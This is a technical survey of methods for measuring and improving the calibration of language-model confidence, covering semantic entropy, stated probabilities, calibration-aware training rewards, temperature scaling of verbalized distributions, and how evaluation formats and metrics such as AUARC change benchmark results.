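Instead of reporting the frequency of the top answer, many papers measure how widely the answers are spread. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is

−Σ P(class) × ln P(class).

Semantic entropy is zero when all replies have the same meaning and highest when every class of meaning is equally likely. Researchers can weight the classes by string probabilities if these are available. Otherwise they use how often each class appears among the replies.

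Frequencies from a few replies underestimate the entropy, mainly because rare classes don't appear. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the size of this error, (r − 1)/2k for r classes and k replies. With four classes and ten replies, the estimate is about 0.15 too low, and the maximum entropy is 1.39. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

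McCabe and colleagues reduce the error by estimating how many classes are missing. Part of their method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't observed. If three of ten replies belong to classes that appear only once, the estimated probability that the next reply will belong to a new class is about 30%. In every case across five models and four datasets, their correction brought estimates from ten replies closer to a reference value from 100 replies. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which combines similar ideas, found that such corrections help most when there are very few replies.

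Semantic entropy can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but it isn't a probability. Yu and colleagues convert it into a confidence by raising e to minus the entropy. When two answers are equally likely, this gives 0.5, as it should. For answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.72, so a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident.

They also used agreement between replies as a training signal. Their reward favours correct replies that agree with the model's other replies and wrong replies that don't. Average ECE over four question sets fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.259 to 0.111 for a Qwen model. Rewarding correctness alone left both nearly unchanged, at 0.186 and 0.258. However, on test questions from the same dataset as the training questions, the Llama model was less accurate with the new reward (27.0%) than with the reward for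 correctness alone (30.8%).

### Getting by with fewer replies

Drawing 50 replies to every question is too slow for most products. Zollo and colleagues draw only two replies per question, and only while fitting their method. For each question in a calibration set, they record whether the second reply agrees with the first. One such result is weak evidence about that question, but its expected value is the first answer's true frequency. They pool the results of questions with similar token probabilities to estimate how often such answers recur. The fitted method then needs only one reply to each new question. A version for closed models uses a separate model to process the question and reply instead of relying on token probabilities.

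The method needs no answer key, and it substantially improved calibration across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it covers agreement between replies rather than correctness, and the bound on the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/6), where n is the number of calibration questions. Making the bound ten times smaller would take about a million times as many questions.

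Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, instead train a small open model to imitate the sampled replies of a closed one. To judge a new reply, they run it through the small model and read the logits. Even a model 1% of the original's size detected wrong answers better than earlier methods for closed models. Their reliability score is the negative product of two uncertainty measures, so an evaluator would still need questions with known answers to convert it into a probability.

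## Can a model state its probabilities in words?

An evaluator who can't see token probabilities or sample twenty replies to every question can ask the model to write a probability in its answer. This stated confidence can be a single number for the label the model chose or a full distribution over the labels. In reply to "wake me at seven", for example, the voice assistant's model might write "alarm_set, 80%", or it might give 0.80 for alarm_set, 0.15 for alarm_query and 0.05 for calendar_set.

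A single stated probability is enough to compute ECE, AUROC and a Brier score for whether the answer is correct. A stated distribution also gives the second most likely label and allows a log score over all the labels. Both forms refer to the intent rather than its wording, so alternatives such as "set an alarm" take no probability away from alarm_set.

A model generates a stated probability, such as "80%", the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process guarantees that the number matches how often the model would choose the label alarm_set, or how often that choice is right. Only experiments can show whether it matches either one.

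### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

In 2022, Lin and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind, using GPT-3 and 21 types of arithmetic problem. They divided the types into subtasks, for example by the number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each subtask that involved addition or subtraction. They used its accuracy on each subtask as the target confidence for every answer in that subtask. If GPT-3 got 30% of a subtask right, the training examples paired all its answers there, right or wrong, with "30%". These targets can be poor for individual questions. Lin and colleagues point out that 10 × 10 would get a low target because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3.

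After training on about 10,000 examples, the model answered two new sets of test questions. One set had questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The other had multiplication and division. The table compares the stated number with the normalised probability of the answer's tokens, the probability of "True" after separate training, and a constant confidence chosen using the training questions. Calibration error here is ECE with the same number of answers in each bin.

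| Confidence | Several correct answers, Brier score | Several correct answers, calibration error | Multiplication and division, Brier score | Multiplication and division, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

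The stated number was clearly best on the first set. Token probabilities are at a disadvantage there, because a model that can produce dozens of suitable primes has to divide its probability among them. On multiplication and division, the stated number had the largest calibration error of the four, and its Brier score was no better than the constant's. GPT-3 had learned to state useful numbers, but this ability carried over to only one of the two new sets.

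### Asking without training

A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* showed that post-trained models could state usable probabilities without special training. It tested five models on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. One prompt asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the evaluators took the most probable guess. The paper compared these with the share of the most frequent answer among ten replies. The table gives ECE:

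| Model | SciQ, ten replies | SciQ, one guess | SciQ, four guesses | TruthfulQA, ten replies | TruthfulQA, one guess | TruthfulQA, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
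| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

With the trivia questions included, asking the model for one guess and its probability gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than estimating the probability from ten replies in 12 of 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, did so in 14. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Having the model reason before answering didn't improve calibration. The researchers also tested phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. For some models, these phrases worked about as well as numbers.

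The ten replies were a weak baseline, however. The frequency of the top answer in a small sample is too high on average, and the Claude models ran with a top-p setting of 0.7, which removes rare answers. For GPT-3.5, which ran without this truncation, doubling the number of replies made little difference, so small samples probably don't explain the whole gap. The stated numbers also weren't always better at ranking answers. One measure in the paper averages accuracy on the most confident answers over every possible cutoff. For Claude 1 on SciQ, it fell from 0.786 with ten replies to 0.667 with four guesses. Comparisons with token probabilities are also unsettled, since Kim and Kang found that which method does better can change with the text before the answer.

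### Models from 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered physical reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model wrote a letter and a number from 0 to 100. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets an average Brier score of 0.1875.

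Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a useful baseline is the score from stating the same probability every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103. Stating 82.7% every time would have scored a worse 0.143, so its stated probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 but was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's stated probabilities were much more informative than Gemini's,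 though one volunteer is a small sample.

Some of the stated probabilities look more like default values than estimates. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, even though they were right considerably more often.

Small open reasoning models, by contrast, rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a set of mathematics problems. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and most of its wrong answers also came with high confidence.

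### The case for reporting probabilities as content

Stated probabilities have a mixed record, but Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the strongest case for preferring them on principle. They argue that a token probability is the wrong kind of quantity for the purpose, however accurately an evaluator can measure it.

The paper's main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A base model asked to continue "The coin landed on" estimates what people write next, and people may write "heads" more often than coins land that way. If a model is instead asked to predict the next toss, and its training rewards correct predictions, it gets the most reward by always answering "heads". The ideal token probability of "heads" is then 1, even if the model knows that the true probability is 60%.

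The conflict disappears if the user asks for the probability of heads and the model writes "60%", which is both accurate and an honest report of what the model has learned about the coin. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the model predicts a distribution and writes it as its answer. They regard the overconfidence that researchers find in post-trained models' token probabilities as a category error rather than a calibration failure, since those probabilities were never meant to match the chance that an answer is correct. They accept that current models often state poor probabilities but think better knowledge and reasoning can fix this, whereas token probabilities have the wrong target.

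Wagner and Abend's account fits post-trained models, whose token probabilities are mostly overconfident, but it fits base models less well. They cite Kadavath and colleagues among the papers that generally found poor calibration, but the largest base models in that paper were well calibrated on lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same for nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence. Wagner and Abend allow that the probabilities of text and events agree when the text faithfully reports events, which may explain the result. People who write quizzes and textbooks usually know the answers, so a base model's uncertainty about what they wrote is also its uncertainty about which answer is correct. This explanation covers factual questions but not every event. For example, Wagner and Abend mention that language models overestimate how common green bananas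 are, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

The argument also describes an ideal that real post-trained models don't reach. If they always gave their most likely answer a probability of exactly 1, no correction could recover any information from that probability. In the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, adjusting a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human preferences, so its probabilities still contained information. An evaluator can use such probabilities as confidences if they match the share of correct answers, whatever the training was meant to produce.

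Asking a model for a probability doesn't by itself train it to state an accurate one. A reward that depends only on the answer is the same whatever probability the model states, and people who compare two replies may prefer the more confident one. Wagner and Abend's argument holds only if training also scores the stated probability.

### Rewarding calibrated statements

Such training exists. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe a reward called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward for a correct answer:

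R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the model earns the highest average reward by stating a confidence c equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. That average is p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose A is correct with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Answering A earns 0.36 on average with a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 with a confidence of 1, while answering B with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16.

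In practice, reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues call the distribution of stated numbers before this training the confidence prior, and they prove that a narrow prior slows learning. If the model states the value c_i with probability π_i, the learning signal for that value is

π_i × (u_i − J)

where u_i is the expected reward for stating c_i and J is the average reward over all the values. Take an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, and a model that states either 0.95 or 0.5. The right choice is 0.5. If the model states it half the time, the signal in its favour is 0.05. If the model states it 1% of the time, the signal is 0.002, about 25 times weaker.

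This agrees with their results from training Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't improve, because the model mostly moved probability among a few high values. It could match its average confidence to its average accuracy that way without learning to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, while its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

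Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence values the model states before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 60% of the answers are right, a right one gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, which average to 0.6 over the 50 responses. About 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers sample equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model then learns to state its confidence from all the sampled responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. In tests with five reinforcement learning methods on 16 benchmarks, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with similar accuracy.

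*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports success with training a model on its stated confidence. After this training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The paper argues that the pretrained model already contained the necessary information and that training made it better at putting that information into words.

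### Totals, order and wording

A model can make more mistakes when it states a full distribution than when it states a single number. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B for distributions over two sentiments in film reviews, six emotions, and the 60 intents of the MASSIVE dataset. Both Claude models wrote distributions that summed to one for more than 95% of the reviews and of the emotion texts, but less often for the 60 intents. Mixtral's distributions summed to one for about 75% of the reviews, 74% of the emotion texts and 58% of the intent texts. An evaluator can divide each probability by the total to make the distribution sum to one, but this doesn't correct other errors in the probabilities.

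The order of the labels had little effect on the overall results. With five orders of the six emotions, Claude 3's accuracy stayed close to 54% and its ECE close to 0.04. These averages can hide changes on individual texts, as they do with lettered options.

Rewording the prompt sometimes changed the stated probability a lot. When the researchers asked Claude 3 for two decimal places instead of one, its probability that a review was positive usually moved by less than 0.2, but for two reviews it fell from 0.9 to 0.15. One of those reviews was positive and the other negative, so the change made one answer wrong and corrected the other.

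Probabilities can also contradict each other across separate questions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took 160 texts with three possible labels each and asked whether each label applied, then, separately, whether it didn't. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with stated probabilities and with the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, along with Jev, the typed decision model whose output is a probability. The table covers 480 pairs of questions, and an answer counts as "yes" if its probability is above 0.5:

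| Source of the probabilities | Average total | Average distance from one | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 1.05 | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.74 | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |

In each reply, Qwen stated probabilities for both "yes" and "no", which the researchers rescaled to sum to one. The contradictions appear only between replies. They matter in practice because a program that accepts every claim with a probability above 0.5 would have accepted both a statement and its negation in 47 cases.

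The first-token probabilities of the same model were more than twice as inconsistent, and they erred in the opposite direction. So part of the inconsistency comes from how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) found a similar inconsistency in the probabilities that models that process images assign to option letters. An option made by merging two others should receive the sum of their probabilities, but in 23% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, it received at least five percentage points less than the likelier of the two had received alone.

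Stronger models may give more consistent probabilities. Li, He and Li cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly one. But probabilities can be consistent without being useful. A model that always gave each of three labels a probability of 1/3, and each negation 2/3, would pass all of Li, He and Li's tests, but its probabilities wouldn't help a reader tell which label fits a text.

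### The repeated-softmax error

Stated distributions often need recalibration. Temperature scaling works on logits, and an evaluator who has only stated probabilities may be tempted to put those in their place. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues warn that this applies a softmax to numbers that already are probabilities, and so flattens them. With stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, which should change nothing, the first becomes

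e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1) = 2.46 / (2.46 + 1.11) = 0.69.

The distortion grows with the number of labels. With K labels, no result at this temperature can exceed e / (K − 1 + e), even if the model states a probability of 1. The limit is 0.73 for two labels, 0.35 for six and 0.04 for the 60 intents.

Taking logarithms first avoids the problem. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are −0.11 and −2.30, and the softmax turns these back into 0.9 and 0.1. These logarithms can differ from the original logits only by a constant, which does not affect the softmax. At a temperature T, the method is equivalent to raising each stated probability to the power 1/T and renormalising, which also corrects probabilities that do not sum to one. *Just Ask for Calibration* used the same formula for its temperature scaling.

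Temperature scaling, when applied to the logarithms of the stated probabilities, lowered ECE in all nine combinations of model and dataset that Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tested at a generation temperature of 0. For Claude 2, ECE fell from 3.7% to 3.1% on film reviews, from 7.1% to 3.3% on emotions and from 14.5% to 7.2% on intents.

Yet their own appendix shows that the faulty procedure often did better once they had fitted a temperature for it:

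| Model | Average ECE, with logarithms | Average ECE, direct softmax | Average log score, with logarithms | Average log score, direct softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.1% | 2.6% | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.6% | 5.9% | 1.57 | 1.10 |

The direct softmax had the better log score in all nine combinations, likely because the models often stated a probability of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a billionth to every probability before taking logarithms. Suppose a model gives one intent a probability of 1 and the other 59 zero, and one of the 59 is correct. With logarithms and a temperature of 1.5, the log score for this answer is about 13.8. With the direct softmax and a temperature of 0.17, close to the fitted values for intents, it is about 6.0, because e^0 = 1 and so every label keeps some probability. Adding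 more than a billionth might give the logarithmic method the same advantage, but the researchers didn't test this.

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues still reject the direct softmax as incorrect. Their objection is sound when the temperature is 1 or when someone wants to interpret the temperature. The direct method needed temperatures between 0.16 and 0.37, which normally indicate an underconfident model, but these models were mostly overconfident. For an evaluator who only wants a correction that works on new answers, however, the method's results on held-out data matter more than its derivation.

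### Predicting confidence from the text

If a model's own probabilities are unreliable, a second model can learn to produce better ones. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, APRICOT, which needs only the questions, the first model's answers and an answer key for training.

APRICOT converts each training question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar questions together. It then uses the main model's accuracy in each group as the target confidence for every answer in that group, much as Lin and colleagues used accuracy on arithmetic subtasks. If the model gets seven of ten questions about European rivers right, the target for all ten answers is 0.7. DeBERTa, a small language model, learns to predict these targets from the text of the question and answer. It can then give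 a confidence for a new answer without access to the main model.

The researchers tested this on Vicuna 7B, an open model, and GPT-3.5, with about 12,000 training questions from each of two datasets. One contained trivia and the other questions about a passage of text. The token scores in the table are length-normalised probabilities of the answer, and the stated scores are percentages that the model wrote:

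| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, APRICOT | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, trivia | 58% | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, passages | 44% | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 85% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, passages | 55% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

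APRICOT was the best of the three at separating right from wrong answers in every row, though its ECE was not always the lowest. On trivia, GPT-3.5's stated percentages had an ECE of only 0.01, but their Brier score was 0.13, the same as if GPT-3.5 had stated 85% every time. APRICOT was only slightly more informative there, with a Brier score of 0.12. On the passage questions, APRICOT's Brier score for GPT-3.5 was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the stated percentages and about 0.25 for stating the same percentage every time.

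Much of what APRICOT learns is which questions are hard for the main model. It did fairly well from the question alone, and better when also given the main model's answer and reasoning. In some cases, adding the main model's stated confidence to the input lowered the calibration error further, so even a poorly calibrated number can be useful to a trained predictor. Ulmer and colleagues warn that the predictor, like any neural network, may fail on questions unlike those in its training data.

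## Which output format suits which evaluation?

An evaluator can get a confidence value by scoring labels, reading the token probabilities of a generated answer, sampling repeatedly, asking the model for a number, or sending threshold queries. These methods require different kinds of access to the model and give probabilities of different events.

| Format | Access needed | Calls per question | What the number is a probability of | Sums to one? | Main fault |
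|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label scoring | Probabilities of tokens the evaluator chooses | One for single-token labels, otherwise up to one per label | The model writing this label, given that it writes one of the labels | Yes, after renormalisation | The model might write something else in use |
| Generation with token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens written | One | The model writing exactly this text | Only over all possible texts | Each wording of an answer has its own probability |
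| Repeated sampling | Text | Often 10 to 50 | The model giving this answer in any wording | Yes, if unmatched replies have their own class | Cost, and noise in small samples |
| Stated confidence | Text | One | The answer being correct, as the model puts it | Only if the model writes a full distribution that adds up | Few distinct values, often too high |
| Threshold queries | Adjustable token bias and greedy decoding | One to estimate averages, about seven to locate one probability | The model choosing "true" over "false" | Yes, over the two options | Works only for two options |

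Only a stated confidence is meant as the probability that the answer is correct. The other numbers, such as label probabilities, measure how likely the model is to write each answer, so an evaluator can use them as confidences only after checking them against an answer key. In practice, the choice of format often depends on what the evaluation software supports.

### Likelihood tasks and generation tasks

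The LM Evaluation Harness is an open-source program for running benchmarks on language models. According to its *LM Base Class* page, a likelihood request returns the log-probability of a given text, such as one possible answer to a question, and whether greedy decoding would have produced that text. If greedy decoding would have produced none of the labels, the evaluator knows that the model would have written something else. A generation request returns the text that the model writes before it reaches a stopping sequence. The page advises developers to use likelihood requests whenever possible.

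The same dataset can supply both kinds of task. The LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats* page lists four built-in formats. In the first, the harness scores the letters of listed options, and in the second, it scores the full text of each answer without listing the options. In the third, the model writes a letter, and in the fourth, it reasons and then writes a free-form answer. An evaluator switches between them by adding one word to the task's name, so a reader can't tell from the benchmark's name alone how the evaluator scored it.

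Likelihood tasks need a completions endpoint, which accepts raw text for the model to continue. They don't work with chat endpoints, which accept a list of messages, according to the LM Evaluation Harness' *API Model Backend* page. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* adds that the endpoint must support a setting called echo, which returns the prompt's tokens with their probabilities. Without echo, the evaluation program can't get the probability of a label appended to the prompt. The program also needs the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to find where the prompt ends and the label begins.

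These requirements exclude most closed chat models. Generation tasks accept any model that returns text, but they put base models at a disadvantage, because a base model may continue the question instead of answering it. Sometimes nobody chooses the format. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* explains that tasks supporting both endpoints use chat by default.

NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* presents likelihood scoring as a direct measurement of confidence, but the results it describes are accuracy and length-normalised accuracy. To measure calibration, an evaluator has to save the log-probability of every label and renormalise the probabilities across the labels.

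Accuracy isn't comparable between the two kinds of task either. A likelihood task always selects one of the options, so a model that has learned nothing still gets about 25% of four-option questions right. In a generation task, the same model may get 0% because it never writes a readable answer letter. Generation can also let a model reason before it answers, which likelihood scoring doesn't.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scored open models by likelihoods and closed models by generated text. It argues that likelihoods avoid parsing errors and random variation from sampling. Both advantages are real, but they apply only to the open models, so a gap between the two groups could come from the scoring method. The paper also argues that likelihoods reduce the influence of option order, which is true when the prompt doesn't list the options. When it does list them, the probabilities of the option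 letters have their own position bias.

### A case in which the format reversed the ranking

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They compared label scoring with generated answers on two of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench and the 100 computer security questions of MMLU. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to be left out because their interfaces didn't return the probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent for the other eight:

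| Model | RedSage-Bench, text | RedSage-Bench, labels | MMLU security, text | MMLU security, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 85.9 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 83.0 |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
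| RedSage-Qwen3 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

On RedSage-Bench, label scoring moved Gemma-4 from seventh place to first and Qwen3.6 from a tie for first to seventh. Most of these models scored about the same in both formats, with a median difference of only 2.8 points, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which model will be the exception. The format that gives a model the higher score can also vary by benchmark. Qwen3.6 did worse with labels on RedSage-Bench but far better with them on the MMLU questions.

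When two formats give different scores, even the higher one may be wrong. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and grading, and used a language model to extract the answers, Gemma-4 got 90% of the MMLU security questions right and GPT-OSS got 86%. The scores from both earlier formats had been at least 24 points too low for these two models, far more than the sampling error on 100 questions.

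Scores based on generated text also depend on settings such as the output token limit and the treatment of unreadable answers. On another benchmark in the audit, the program allowed only five output tokens, fewer than GPT-5.4's provider accepted. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the grader found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On a third benchmark, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were right. The official program ignored the unreadable answers and reported 100%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

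*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) isolated two of these settings with Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems. Raising the output limit from 8 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%. Using three rules to extract answers from the same set of replies gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37%.

### When a model states only eight values

The format also determines how finely an evaluator can separate confident answers from doubtful ones. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models classified film reviews by sentiment, with two labels in one dataset (SST-2) and five in another. They also sorted questions into ten topics and judged how well products matched shopping searches.

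On the 872 reviews in SST-2, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. The values still clustered when the models reasoned first, and they clustered more on a scale from 0 to 9 than on one from 0 to 100.

When a model gives few distinct confidence values, users have few thresholds to choose from. A user who rejects the 23.6% of SST-2 answers with the lowest confidence gets 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. Someone who requires 98% must therefore reject another 16% of all answers, even though the lower threshold misses the target by only one correct answer out of about 666 accepted. Rejecting some of the tied answers at random would reach 98% on average at a rejection rate of about 26%, but chance would then decide which of the tied cases a person sees.

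An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The area under it, AUARC, summarizes the curve in one number, and higher is better. The way an evaluator connects the points on the curve hardly matters when there are thousands of distinct confidences, but it affects AUARC a great deal when there are only a handful, because the curve then has few points.

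Suppose an evaluator draws four replies per question. All four agree on 80% of questions, and the model is right on 70% of these. It is right on 45% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 65%. The curve has a point at 65% with nothing rejected and another at 70% with the disputed fifth rejected. By convention, it ends at 100% accuracy when everything is rejected. Connecting the points with straight lines gives an area of

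0.2 × 0.675 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.815.

A stepped curve keeps accuracy level until the next threshold, which gives

0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.690.

The straight line to the end shows accuracy rising from 70% to 100%. No user could obtain that improvement, because the remaining answers all have the same confidence, and rejecting them at random would leave accuracy at about 70%.

The real results show a drop of the same size. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B over the four datasets, with cost relative to asking for a label alone:

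| Method | Answers at the five most common values | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four replies | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Two guesses with stated confidences | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| Average of four stated confidences | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
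| Label's token probability | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated digits weighted by probability | 1% | not reported | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

Agreement among four replies falls from first to last of the five existing methods when the area is calculated with steps instead of straight lines. The same happened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the four methods that its interface allowed. Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight lines in the published code of several earlier papers, often because the code used a general-purpose function to calculate areas. They recommend steps for everyone, and the example above supports them. The poor result for agreement shouldn't count against sampling in general, though, since four replies allow at most four different frequencies.

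Their new method, the last row of the table, uses the probabilities behind the stated digits. If a model writes "95%", the method calculates

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), for d from 0 to 9.

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens digit contributes an average of 87 and the units digit an average of 4, so the confidence is 91%. This is an approximation, because the interface gives the units digit's probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote.

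On SST-2, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. It matched the average of four stated confidences with a quarter of the computation. But ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer values didn't make the model better calibrated. Asking for two guesses gave the best ECE and AUROC. The method needs token probabilities, so it couldn't be tested on Claude, and it doesn't help evaluators who use stated confidence because they receive only text.

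### Why developers rarely report calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine recent model families, though those reports cover dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. The two researchers meant their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think benchmark results lack calibration scores because of convention rather than difficulty. Multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks already judge whether each answer is correct, so evaluators only need to add the model's confidence to calculate ECE or a Brier score. The omission also affects research that relies on models' confidence. For example, an overconfident model may produce biased rankings when it grades other models, and its confident errors can pass to the next model when it writes training data. Sanz-Guerrero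 and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result and a column for it on leaderboards. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as seriously as missing training settings.

The proposal is easy for a developer to follow, since a developer can read any probability inside the model, but harder for a public leaderboard. A benchmark supplies only the answer key, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that most benchmarks already provide both a confidence and a correctness judgment. The confidence comes from the model, through whatever interface its provider offers. A leaderboard column could therefore mix label probabilities for open models with stated percentages for closed ones, and a difference between two models' scores might reflect only the method. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to name the kind of confidence they test. A leaderboard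 could also require the same kind from every model, and stated confidence is the only kind that nearly every chat model can supply in a single call.

### Comparing base models during training

Label scoring suits a developer who saves a copy of a base model every week to check whether it is improving. With access to the weights, the developer can score labels using little compute, and the model doesn't need to follow instructions. Early copies often can't use option letters, so the developer should score the full text of each answer instead.

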